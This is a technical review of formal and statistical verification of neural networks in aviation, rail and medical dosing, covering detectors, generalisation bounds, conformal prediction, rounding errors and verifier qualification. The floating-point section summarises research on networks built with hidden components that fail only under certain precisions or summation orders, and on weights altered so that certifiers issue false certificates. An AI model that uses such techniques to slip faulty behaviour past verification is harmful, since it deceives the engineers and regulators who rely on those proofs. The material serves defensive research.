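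Suppose the true box is a 10 × 10 square and each predicted edge may be off by 1. The worst case is an 8 × 8 box inside the true one, with an IoU of 64/100 = 0.64, so the property holds. Plain interval arithmetic gives a much lower bound. It combines the smallest overlap (64) with the area of the largest box (144), although no single box has both:

64 / (100 + 144 − 64) ≈ 0.36

This method would fail to prove the property. On the runway images, at the smallest noise level in the published comparison (0.0004), the exact bound certified 97.2 per cent of the detector's boxes, compared with 25 per cent for the interval bound.

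Cohen and colleagues tested a small convolutional detector on 40 synthetic images of the approach to Reykjavík's domestic airport, all in clear weather. With the exact bound, the certified share fell to 27.8 per cent at a noise level of 0.0008. For brightness changes, it was 94.4 per cent at 0.004 and 66.7 per cent at 0.008, which is about two steps on an 8-bit camera's brightness scale. The detector was less stable far from the runway, where a brightness change of 0.002 lowered the guaranteed intersection over union (IoU) to 0.34 in one view.

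A box with a high IoU can still be unusable. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) points out that the box should enclose the whole runway, because estimates of the aircraft's position become unreliable when fewer than three corners are visible. The 8 × 8 box in the example passes the IoU test but cuts off all four corners. The paper therefore adds a second measure, the share of the true box that the predicted box covers. A verifier could check full enclosure even more easily than IoU, since each predicted edge only has to lie on or outside the true one.

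Common detectors such as YOLO produce many boxes at once. The competition's YOLO benchmark uses 52 × 52 colour images. Its network outputs five boxes for each of 169 grid cells, or 845 in total, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). The property to be proved requires at least one box to keep reporting the same object with enough confidence, so it doesn't rule out additional false detections. According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark's 2026 version still replaces the main part of the original YOLOv2 network with a much smaller one.

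### Points on a parked aircraft

Some systems calculate an object's position from particular points on it, called *keypoints*. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, verified a network with about 657,000 parameters that finds 23 keypoints on a parked aeroplane in a 64 × 64 colour image. A separate geometric algorithm then calculates the aeroplane's position relative to the camera.

The requirement applies to this final position, with a basic tolerance of 10 degrees for each rotation and 4, 4 and 20 metres for the three directions. Luo and Liu used a linear approximation to convert this requirement into a joint limit on all the keypoint errors. An earlier method limited the error in each keypoint separately, which is stricter than necessary because errors in different keypoints can partly cancel each other out.

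Luo and Liu added people and vehicles to the photographs and tried to verify the network on all weighted averages of the original and altered images. With one altered image and an object beside the aeroplane, the joint method proved 199 of 200 cases at the basic tolerance, and the earlier method proved 95. At half that tolerance, the joint method proved 196 of 198 cases and the earlier method proved none. At a tenth of the basic tolerance, the joint method proved only 10 of 97 cases, although random sampling found no violation in 86 of the 97. Luo and Liu attribute this gap to loose bounds.

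Cases were harder to prove when objects overlapped the aeroplane. With four altered images, Luo and Liu proved 65 of 126 cases at the basic tolerance. The weighted averages are also an odd way to represent obstacles. Averaging a photograph that includes a person with one that doesn't produces a translucent person, and the set doesn't include a photograph of the same person a metre further left.

### Moving the camera

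Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, a study by the aircraft manufacturer Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, proved robustness to changes in the camera's position and angle. The method works for flat scenes such as runways and road signs, where geometry determines exactly which point of the original photograph appears at each pixel of the new one. If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, for example, the central pixel shows a point that was

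f·tan ψ

pixels away, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 500, a turn of 1 degree moves the picture there by almost 9 pixels.

The value of each pixel is therefore a known but irregular function of ψ. Durand and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They sample the function at several angles and fit straight lines below and above it.
2. They calculate how fast the function can change between samples, and move the lines far enough apart to enclose it everywhere.
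3. They pass the lines to an extended version of Venus, which checks every image whose pixels all lie between their lines for the same angle.

Some of those images could not come from a real camera, so a failed proof doesn't show that camera movement would change the network's answer. The method also assumes that the lens is known and that nothing is in front of the flat surface.

For sideways turns of up to 5 degrees, they certified 25 per cent of test images of handwritten digits and 7 per cent of small photographs. They certified no images for the traffic-sign networks from the competition under any of the six types of movement tested, with 178 timeouts. They also tested a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible, to help the pilot decide whether to land or go around. They certified it for 16 per cent of images when the camera could move by 10 centimetres, and for 1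 per cent when it could turn by 1 degree. An aircraft approaching at 60 metres per second covers 10 centimetres in less than two milliseconds. Nobody had trained this classifier for robustness, so a developer could improve on these figures.

Another approach replaces the photograph with a mathematical model of the camera. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) writes a simple camera's view of the runway lines as a ReLU network and places it in front of the network under test. The input is then the aircraft's position, so one proof can cover a range of positions. For each line, the camera model needs 68 neurons per pixel, or about 70,000 for a 32 × 32 image. Its images contain only lines. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) uses camera geometry to design a network whose position estimates have a certified error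 limit.

### Rail and road

Railway companies currently use AI only where safety doesn't depend on it, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) from the train manufacturer Alstom. They recommend certified robustness as a route to safety-related use but report no proofs of their own. They say AI models typically aim for 80 to 99 per cent accuracy, while the strictest railway safety level allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. The two measures differ, but a network that classified ten images a second with 99 per cent accuracy would make about 360 errors an hour, and the rest of the system would have to catch nearly all the dangerous ones.

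*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) follows that second route for trains. Because verification is hard to scale to large networks, it leaves the perception network unverified and adds a program that checks the network's detections and a shield that blocks unsafe driving decisions. For road vehicles, *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) describes training a small vision system with verification in mind, and concludes that creating networks that are easy to verify remains an open problem.

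### How much of each system the proofs cover

The proofs cover one network in each system, and they usually apply to a reduced version of the camera image. The Airbus classifier takes an input of 1,024 pixels, 2 per cent of the number in the crop from the camera image, and the proofs do not cover the step that reduces the crop to that size.

| System | Covered by the proofs | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
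| Airbus taxiing classifier | Classification of a reduced crop | Finding the object, cropping and resizing |
| Boeing obstacle classifier | The network and its thresholds, near 20 images | The response to the reported class |
| Runway detector | The first of two learned stages | Finding the corners and calculating the position |
| Keypoint detector | The keypoint network | The exact position calculation |
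| Runway visibility classifier | The network and an idealised camera movement | Lens errors, obstructions and the pilot's decision |

Proofs about separate stages of a system don't automatically combine into a proof about the whole. In the landing system that Cohen and colleagues consider, one network draws a box around the runway, and a second network looks for the runway's corners in a crop based on that box. They compared their results for the first network with an earlier study of a corner-finding network and applied the smaller tolerance to the pair. For noise, the first network was stable on every image up to 0.0002, but the second only up to 0.00000001. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) likewise describes the closest earlier keypoint study as limited to one network in isolation and to very slight changes.

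Cohen and colleagues call their combination naive. Noise that moves the detector's box by a few pixels also changes the crop, even if the IoU stays above 0.5. The second network then receives a shifted or rescaled picture, which a proof about noise on the original crop doesn't cover.

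## What can statistical evidence add where proof does not reach?

For networks with hundreds or thousands of inputs, the proofs described so far cover only small regions around individual test points. A developer can use statistics to make claims about the rest of the operational design domain (ODD), because a random sample carries information about the whole population it comes from. These claims are weaker than proofs. Most concern how often something happens, and each depends on how the developer obtained the sample. The four main methods also answer different questions:

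| Method | What the claim is about | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-free testing | How often the system fails in use | Independent trials under operating conditions |
| Generalisation bound | How much worse the average error is in use than on the data at hand | Independent examples that resemble operation |
| Conformal prediction | How often a set of answers contains the correct one | Calibration examples that resemble operation |
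| Randomised smoothing | Whether one decision survives small input changes | The component really uses the smoothed classifier |

### Counting failures in tests

Suppose a system fails each trial with an unknown probability p, independently of the other trials. It then passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which such a run of successes would have only a 5 per cent chance:

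(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 300 trials without a failure, the limit is about 1 per cent, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1 per cent.

The same rule works for hours of operation. Civil aviation usually allows a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, a developer would need about three billion failure-free hours, which is 340 years of continuous flight for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the test would have to run for 4.7 billion hours. If the developer retrains the network to correct the failure, the count strictly starts again, because the result is a different network.

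Testing is more useful when the reliability target is modest. If the rest of the system reliably catches a component's errors, a failure rate of one in 1,000 uses may be enough, and 3,000 trials without a failure would support that rate.

The trials have to be independent, and consecutive camera images are not. If the Airbus taxiing classifier made no mistakes in video from 400 flights, the cautious calculation would count 400 trials rather than millions of images, giving a limit of 3/400, or 0.75 per cent of flights.

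### When operation differs from the sample

The 3/n rule also requires the test conditions to occur as often in the test as in operation. Suppose a camera system passes 3,000 trials in clear weather, which gives a limit of 0.1 per cent. If 2 per cent of its real use is in fog and it fails half the time there, fog alone produces a failure rate of 1 per cent. More trials in clear weather would move the calculated limit even further below the actual failure rate.

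The MLEAP project found a large difference of this kind. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project for EASA from May 2022 to May 2024. They studied three aviation applications: transcription of air traffic control radio, detection of dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, and ACAS Xu. The project's full report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), gives the word error rate (wrong, missing and added words) of Airbus's speech model. The rate was 11.4 per cent on Airbus's own recordings, close to the target of 10 per cent, but 91 per cent on ATCO2, a public collection of recordings.

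Airbus had collected its recordings at French airports, so the model had learned French accents and place names. Further test recordings from those airports, however many, would not have revealed the problem. Two models trained on other public data had more consistent error rates across the two collections, but the better one still got about 35 per cent of words wrong on both.

Cima and colleagues therefore say that any performance guarantee requires inputs in operation to fit the distribution identified during development. A runtime monitor can check for inputs that don't fit.

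### Bounds on the generalisation gap

A *generalisation bound* limits how far a network's average error on new data can exceed its error on the data at hand. The simplest case is a network that was already fixed when the developer drew n independent test examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ measured error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is 1.2 percentage points. This result is often useful, but it uses labelled data that the developer could have trained on.

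The formula doesn't work for training data, because training chose the weights to fit exactly those examples. A bound based on training data has to hold for every network that training could have produced. If there are H such networks, the added term becomes

√((ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A network with k parameters of 32 bits each has 2³²ᵏ possible settings, so ln H is about 22k. The added term is about 0.10 for a network with 13,000 parameters and 13 million training examples, and about 139 for one with 7 million parameters and 4,000 images. Because an error rate can't exceed 1, the second bound is *vacuous*, meaning that it is correct but gives no information.

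Finer bounds also use properties such as the size of the weights or how much they changed during training. MLEAP's partners calculated four of these for each trained network. The bounds apply to the average loss, which must be well below 1 for a network to be useful.

| Application | Parameters | Lowest of four bounds | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | about 13,000 | 0.008 | 0.1 |
| Damage detection | 7 million | 15 | 4,642 |
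| Speech transcription | 310 million | 7 | 16,425 |

The only informative bounds are for ACAS Xu networks, and not every bound for those networks is informative. For one that the partners retrained, five of nine bounds were above 1, which is too high to be informative. A developer who calculates nine bounds and quotes the smallest also has less than 95 per cent confidence in it, unless they calculate each one at a higher confidence level to allow for the choice.

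The ACAS Xu result limits the average error in the scores to a few per cent. As the partners point out, the scores of two advisories can differ by as little as 1 per cent, so a network could meet the bound and still issue the wrong advisory. The average also applies to inputs distributed like the training data, which came from the points of a table, whereas real encounters follow a different distribution.

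The partners tried to get better bounds by shrinking a network that classifies photographs of clothing. When the network had 425,000 parameters, two of its nine bounds fell below 1, at 0.54 and 0.8. The better of these was still about ten times the measured difference between training and test loss, which was 0.05. The smaller network was slightly less accurate, at 89 per cent instead of 91.

Galibert and colleagues conclude that the bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks but are inconclusive for deep ones. In its assessment of the project, EASA (2024) called the bounds from the simple test cases unsatisfactory and said other methods needed investigation. It also called generalisation a key enabler for AI in more critical systems, where tight bounds are needed most.

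### Sets of answers with a known coverage rate

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. In its most common form, it works with any trained network:

1. The developer sets aside n labelled examples that played no part in training, the *calibration set*.
2. They give each example a score that is high when the network does badly, such as 1 minus the probability it assigned to the correct class.
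3. They sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q. Here α is the permitted rate of misses.
4. In operation, the component outputs every class whose score is at most q.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, q is the 90th lowest score. If a new input comes from the same source, the score of its correct class is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to the 99 calibration scores. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being no higher than q. The argument works for networks of any size and accuracy.

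Suppose q is 0.7, and a taxiing classifier gives an object probabilities of 0.55 for aircraft, 0.35 for vehicle and 0.10 for the other classes together. The output contains every class with a probability of at least 0.3, so it is {aircraft, vehicle}. For an estimate of a bearing's remaining life, the score could be the absolute error, and the output would be the estimate plus or minus q.

The calibration examples and the new input must be *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information. This assumption is slightly weaker than independence, but it still fails if operating conditions change after calibration. The rate is also an average over all inputs. If a fifth of a system's use is at night, it can reach 90 per cent overall by being right 95 per cent of the time in daylight and 70 per cent at night. Developers can calibrate each condition separately if they have enough examples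 of it.

The guarantee doesn't limit the size of the sets. A poor network can reach 90 per cent coverage by listing nearly every class, which would not help a pilot. Very low miss rates again require long tests, because a useful threshold for α = one in a billion needs about a billion calibration examples.

MLEAP covered conformal prediction only briefly. Its full report for EASA suggests that the average size of the prediction sets could help assess how well a network generalises, but leaves the exact connection to further research.

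### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* addresses local robustness, which conformal prediction does not, and it works for networks too large for a deterministic verifier. The component makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies the noisy copies and returns the most common class. The noise in each input feature follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The original network and this procedure together form a new classifier, called the *smoothed classifier*.

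Suppose the most common class has a probability of at least p among noisy copies of x, where p is more than one half. The smoothed classifier then gives the same class for every change to x whose Euclidean length is less than

r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, so r is about 1.16.

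The formula comes from the worst case. A change to x shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and some copies may cross into another class. For a given p, the shift does the most damage if a flat boundary at right angles to it separates the classes. After a shift of length d, the original class still has a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

In the example, a shift of 0.5 can lower the probability from 99 to 91 per cent. A shift of 1.16 can lower it to 50 per cent, at which point the majority may change.

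A Euclidean radius of 1.16, spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a small colour photograph, allows each value to change by only 0.021, or about five steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the developer estimates it from a finite number of noisy copies of the input and uses a lower confidence limit. If the network assigns the same class to 9,900 of 10,000 copies, the limit at 99.9 per cent confidence is about 0.9865, which reduces the radius from 1.16 to 1.11. Even if all 10,000 get the same class, the radius is only 1.6, and ten times as many copies would raise it to 1.9. Each certificate has up to a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, so a developer who issues 1,000 of them should expect up to one error.

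This use of statistics has an advantage over the other three because the developer generates the noise, so the copies are independent and have the right distribution by design. The certificate for a given input holds even if that input is unlike anything in the test data. But it doesn't show that the class is correct, and the developer still needs representative data to estimate how many inputs in operation would have a large enough radius.

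The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. The original network, run once on the original input, might give a different answer after a much smaller change. The aircraft therefore has to run the smoothed version, which requires 10,000 runs of the network every second at 1,000 copies per image and ten images a second. The vote comes from a finite sample, so it can occasionally differ from the true majority when two classes are close. A larger σ increases the radius for a given p, but it also hides more of the image, which lowers p and the accuracy.

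### MLEAP's comparison of methods

MLEAP also compared three groups of methods for checking stability and robustness. Statistical methods measure performance on selected data, formal methods prove properties, and empirical methods such as field trials rely on expert judgement. Galibert and colleagues rate them as follows:

| Question | Statistical | Formal | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does training on slightly different data give a similar model? | Suitable | Not suitable | Not suitable |
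| Is the trained model stable? | Suitable | Suitable | Limited confidence |
| Does it cope with corner cases? | Suitable | Together with statistical methods | For specific catastrophic scenarios |
| Which inputs does an output depend on? | Not suitable | Together with expert assessment | Expert judgement |
| Can the whole system reach an unsafe state? | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |
| How far does the method scale? | Through sampling | Locally | Needs people |

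Numalis makes Saimple, one of the formal tools that the project rated and used, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. The experiments in the full report for EASA provide more detail than the ratings.

One experiment used a small network that detects craters in 32 × 32 greyscale images to help a spacecraft land. When every pixel could change by one grey level, the more precise of two bounding methods proved 1,212 of 1,312 images stable. At two grey levels, it proved only 157. The partners did not search for counterexamples, so they could not tell whether the network or the loose bounds caused the drop.

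They then modelled a realistic camera fault, a bright streak from gamma radiation. Only the pixels along the streak could change, but they could take any value from black to white. The verifier still proved 50 per cent of images stable. The share was 68 per cent for one class and 25 per cent for the other, which led the partners to suspect that the network had not learned the second class properly.

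The damage detector was much larger, with over 21 million parameters. Saimple analysed 48 photographs. Each analysis took about half an hour and allowed the pixels on and around each detected defect to change by at most one level. All the detections stayed stable, including the wrong ones. For a region of 50 × 50 pixels, such a proof covers 3²⁵⁰⁰ different images, far more than anyone could test. The bounds were too loose to give any result for larger changes.

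Statistical tests could go further than the proofs. The partners applied blur, noise and brightness changes of increasing strength to 522 test images, and the detector's performance dropped sharply under most of these changes. The proofs alone would have given a much more favourable impression of the detector than these tests did.

The two results also come from different networks. To make the proofs faster, the partners had replaced the detector's activation function and retrained it, but they ran the blur tests on the original. On a small test set, the retrained network scored 80 per cent average precision for one class of defect and 15 per cent for another, while the original scored 52 and 67 per cent. An assessor could not combine the proofs and the blur tests as if they were evidence about one component.

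EASA also asks developers to analyse the stability of the learning algorithm, which requires repeated retraining. For a network that classifies heart rhythms, leaving out one training example per class changed the test accuracy by up to about 10 percentage points. A developer therefore cannot carry a test result over to a retrained version of the network. The partners could not do the analysis for the large speech models, because one training run on their server would have taken an estimated 2,000 days. EASA has since listed the stability objective for clarification.

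In the heart rhythm experiment, several examples that became unstable turned out to have wrong labels. The stability proofs therefore unexpectedly helped to find errors in the data that the statistical tests depended on.

Galibert and colleagues recommend combining methods to cover as much of the input space as practical. One way is to treat each proof as the outcome of a trial. In Elboher and colleagues' tests with brightness shifts of up to 0.1, the Airbus taxiing classifier gave a correct and provably robust answer for 1,073 of 1,342 images. If those images were independent samples from operation, the developer could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the same holds for at least 78 per cent of all images in operation. Images from the same flight resemble each other, so the developer can justify only a lower figure, which would not apply to airports or weather missing from the recordings.

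## Does a proof about a model hold for the software that runs?

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with real numbers. The inference model, the converted version that runs on the aircraft's hardware, rounds its results, may add numbers in a different order and may store them in fewer bits. For ordinarily trained networks, these differences are usually too small to change a decision, but a proof that leaves them out doesn't rule out such a change. The verifier is also a program and can contain errors.

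### Rounding and the order of a sum

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) but not 2²⁴ + 1, which the processor rounds back to 2²⁴. The same three numbers can therefore give two different sums:

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0

(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

In 64-bit arithmetic both sums are 1, and the problem only starts at 2⁵³.

Every neuron adds up many products, and the order depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the network handles at once. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the effect. In any order, the rounding error in a sum of n products wᵢhᵢ is at most about

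n·u·Σ|wᵢhᵢ|

where u is 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) in 32-bit arithmetic. For a neuron with 50 inputs whose products have absolute values adding up to 10, the error is at most 0.00003. Errors accumulate from layer to layer, but a proved margin of 0.1, as in the earlier two-neuron example, would normally leave plenty of room. In 16-bit arithmetic u is 2⁻¹¹, and the limit for the same neuron rises to 0.24. Large values that cancel each other are also dangerous. In the sum with 2²⁴, the limit is about 6 although the true answer is only 1.

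### Networks that behave differently on different machines

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) tested whether verifiers detect such differences. They built five versions of a handwritten-digit classifier, each with a hidden component that changes the answers depending on the precision or the order of a sum. Each of the two precision-sensitive versions classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in one precision and 0.11 per cent in the other.

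The researchers ran the three order-sensitive versions in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, two processor types and two batch sizes. On a graphics processor with PyTorch, one version scored 98.11 per cent when it handled ten images at a time but 0.11 per cent with one at a time. Another version failed in only one environment. The third did not fail in any, although some possible orders would have made it fail.

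They then ran eight verification methods, including β-CROWN and DeepPoly, in ten configurations. A configuration passed if it certified none of 100 test images.

| Hidden behaviour depends on | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|
| A precision other than the verifier's | 0 of 10 |
| Order of a sum, easiest version | 10 of 10 |
| Order of a sum, harder version | 4 of 10 |
| Order of a sum, hardest version | 0 of 10 |

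The methods are sound for the real-number network, but that guarantee did not carry over to the software that runs. Careful verifiers round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the limits contain both the exact result and the rounded result of adding in the verifier's own order. If that order is (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1, every step is exact and both limits are 1. The deployed network may instead compute (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in single precision. A verifier with exact arithmetic would also miss this.

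These networks show what a malicious supplier could do, but not how often ordinary training produces such faults. The results matter most to a developer who buys or downloads trained weights. Szász and colleagues offer no finished remedy, but note that bound propagation becomes sound if the deployed system performs its operations in a fixed order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. An avionics developer who controls both hardware and software can arrange this more easily than a data centre operator.

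### How large the discrepancies are

Lipschitz certificates usually overstate the network's sensitivity, so the resulting margin might have been large enough to cover rounding errors. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Toby Murray tested this on networks for handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs, using a certifier that makes no rounding errors.

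False certificates exist for all three networks, but in 32-bit arithmetic the search found them only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. In 16-bit arithmetic the radii were 0.0004 to 0.009. At the radii people normally use for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, Murray found no false certificate for any test image.

He then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew about a million times while the real-number calculation stayed almost the same. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The certifier issued false certificates at the normal radii for at least 24, 204 and 370 test images, or 0.25, 2.5 and 7.9 per cent of those it certified. It could not distinguish the altered networks from the originals because their Lipschitz constants were the same.

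Murray's remedy adds a rounding term, E, to the usual condition that the margin exceed L·ε:

margin > L·ε + E

Here L is an upper bound on how fast the margin changes, and E is an upper bound on the rounding error at the input plus the largest rounding error at any other input within ε of it. Running the network on the same input in 64-bit arithmetic measures part of the error and gives a less cautious E. The table shows the share of test inputs certified for 32-bit networks.

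| Task | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | Included, with measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Clothing | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| Particle collisions | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

Murray attributes the large loss on photographs to their large input values relative to the small radius. Network size doesn't explain it, because a network with the same architecture for handwritten characters lost only 1.2 points. Including the rounding caused no loss in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method certified no inputs.

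Few other tools account for rounding in the network. ERAN, which contains DeepPoly, accounts for it in every product, but its 32-bit mode verified at most 0.02 per cent of images on four of Murray's five image tasks. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic throughout. Marabou's proofs about the Airbus taxiing classifier and Boeing's collision avoidance planner therefore apply to real-number versions of those networks. They probably also hold for the running versions where the margin is large, but a developer would have to check its size.

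### Errors in the verifier

Coding errors can do more damage than rounding errors. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports two bugs in an existing Lipschitz certifier. On a network built to expose one of them, the certifier reported 98.42 per cent of 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. An attack found counterexamples for 8,682 of those images. The certifier also estimated each layer's sensitivity with a method that approaches the true value from below, so its estimates could be too small even without bugs.

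Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool that proves code meets its specification. Their certifier calculates with exact fractions and gradually tightens an upper bound on each layer's sensitivity. It certified 95.74 per cent of digit images, compared with 95.76 per cent for the unverified program.

Computing the constants for the photograph network took 19 hours, although certifying each output then took only about 8 milliseconds. Murray's later version computes the constants in 19.5 seconds by doing most of the work in 64-bit arithmetic and tracking the error. The Dafny certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and its proof assumes two facts about matrices without proving them. The proof also assumes that the network runs in real arithmetic, which is why Murray could find false certificates.

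### Certificates that a small program can check

A Lipschitz certifier is short enough to prove correct, but a general verifier is a large library optimised for speed. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) considers it nearly infeasible to verify such a program directly. The alternative is to make the verifier produce a *proof certificate* for each result and to trust only the program that checks the certificate.

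The two-neuron network shows what a certificate contains. The verifier has to show that no x between −1 and 1 gives y ≤ 0. For x ≥ 0 both neurons are active, so

a − x = 0

b − x − 0.5 = 0

y − 0.6 − a + b = 0

The certificate for this case is the list of multipliers 1, −1 and 1. Multiplying each equation by its multiplier and adding the results gives y − 0.1 = 0, which contradicts y ≤ 0. Checking the multipliers takes one line of arithmetic, although finding them may take a long search. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution.

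A full certificate is a tree with a list of multipliers for every case. The checker also has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that each bound used, such as b ≤ 0.5 when x ≤ 0, is valid. According to *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), the tree copies the verifier's search, so a query that needs thousands of cases produces a large certificate.

Marabou can produce these certificates, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that its original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) present a new checker that uses exact arithmetic. They wrote it in Imandra, a language that lets users run a program and prove properties of the same code. They proved that the step with the multipliers is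 correct and proved several properties of the case splits, but left a proof of the whole checker to future work.

On 90 proofs about a robot's navigation network, the original checker took about 0.05 seconds on average and the new one took about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. That is still practical for a component that needs only a few hundred proofs. Desmartin and colleagues expect better data structures to reduce the gap. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a certificate format that uses exact fractions and would work with different verifiers.

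An exact checker removes the need to trust the search, but the equations it checks still describe the network in real-number arithmetic, so rounding in the aircraft's onboard computer needs separate treatment.

### One definition for running and proving

A network usually passes from the training program to an exchange file and from there to the verifier. Each program may handle details such as image padding differently, so the proof may be about a different function from the one that runs. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by defining the network once in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant with a small trusted core that checks every proof. It uses that same definition to run the network, bound its outputs and check certificates.

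TorchLean includes a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic, so a proof can refer to rounded results. Developers still have to assume that a particular processor matches that model. The proofs also do not cover code for graphics processors, which developers can only test against the definition.

Stronger guarantees covered fewer properties and took longer to compute. Of 30 properties of digit classifiers, Lean proved six using bounds it recomputed, while an external α-CROWN program found bounds good enough to prove 13. The external results count as TorchLean proofs only after Lean has checked them. The six proofs also relied on the computer's ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which Lean's core can't reason about. In another experiment, one stage of a search for a safe controller took 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds with the bit-by-bit model, about 80,000 times as long.

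### The unproved links in a drug-dosing system

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) connects a proof about a network to a proof about the system around it. The network chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. It has two hidden layers and five inputs: drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

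The network has to satisfy

c + peak(f(c)) ≤ C_safe

where c is the current concentration, f(c) the dose, peak(f(c)) the highest concentration that this dose alone would cause, and C_safe the limit. Marabou checks this condition for one patient's constants. A specification language called Vehicle passes the result to Rocq, another proof assistant. The Rocq proof then shows, one dose after another, that the total stays below the limit for any number of doses. A network verifier alone could not do this, because it considers one decision at a time.

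Several links in this chain remain unproved:

| Link | What the proof takes for granted |
|---|---|
| From Marabou to Rocq | Marabou's answer is correct; Rocq accepts it as an axiom, without a certificate |
| From network to software | The network calculates with real numbers |
| From patient to equations | The body behaves like a single container with known, constant absorption and elimination rates |
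| From blood to input | The measured concentration is exact |

Marabou can't handle strict inequalities, and the automatic translation between the tools replaced them in a way that made the result unsound. Sirman and colleagues worked around this by checking concentrations up to 99 per cent of the limit and requiring a negligible dose above that.

The definitions also leave a gap. The theorem's total counts only the doses that the controller gives. It omits any drug already in the blood at the start, although the theorem allows a starting concentration up to the limit. Including that drug would probably not change the argument much, but Rocq can't detect that a definition leaves something out.

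The theorem also covers only overdosing, so a network that gave almost no drug would satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues trained their network on synthetic patients and did not evaluate how well it treats infections.

### What aviation asks of an analysis tool

DO-330, the tool qualification standard that accompanies DO-178C, applies when a developer relies on a tool's output without checking it separately. The required rigour depends on the software level and on how the developer uses the tool. It runs from tool qualification level 1 (TQL-1), the strictest, to TQL-5, as set out in *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards*:

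| Use of the tool | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development tool that could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Verification tool whose results also replace other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Verification tool used only for its own check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A neural network verifier can miss an error but doesn't introduce one into the airborne software. It would need TQL-5 if the developer used it only to show local robustness, and TQL-4 at software levels A and B if the developer also dropped other tests because of the proofs.

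*Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) explains that DO-333, the formal methods supplement, lets applicants claim credit for proofs without first justifying them as an alternative method. But the applicant has to justify that the method is sound, and state and defend every assumption behind the analysis. One such assumption, that the network calculates with real numbers, is false for the running software, which rounds its results. The applicant would therefore need a limit on the rounding error and proofs that hold with a margin larger than that limit.

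Formal tools for conventional software can meet these standards. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* describes qualification material that the company supplies with its analyser Astrée. However, Tinelli (2015) notes in *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools* that such tools are complex and often depend on tools from other suppliers. If a verifier calls a commercial optimiser, for example, any errors in the optimiser carry over into the safety argument.

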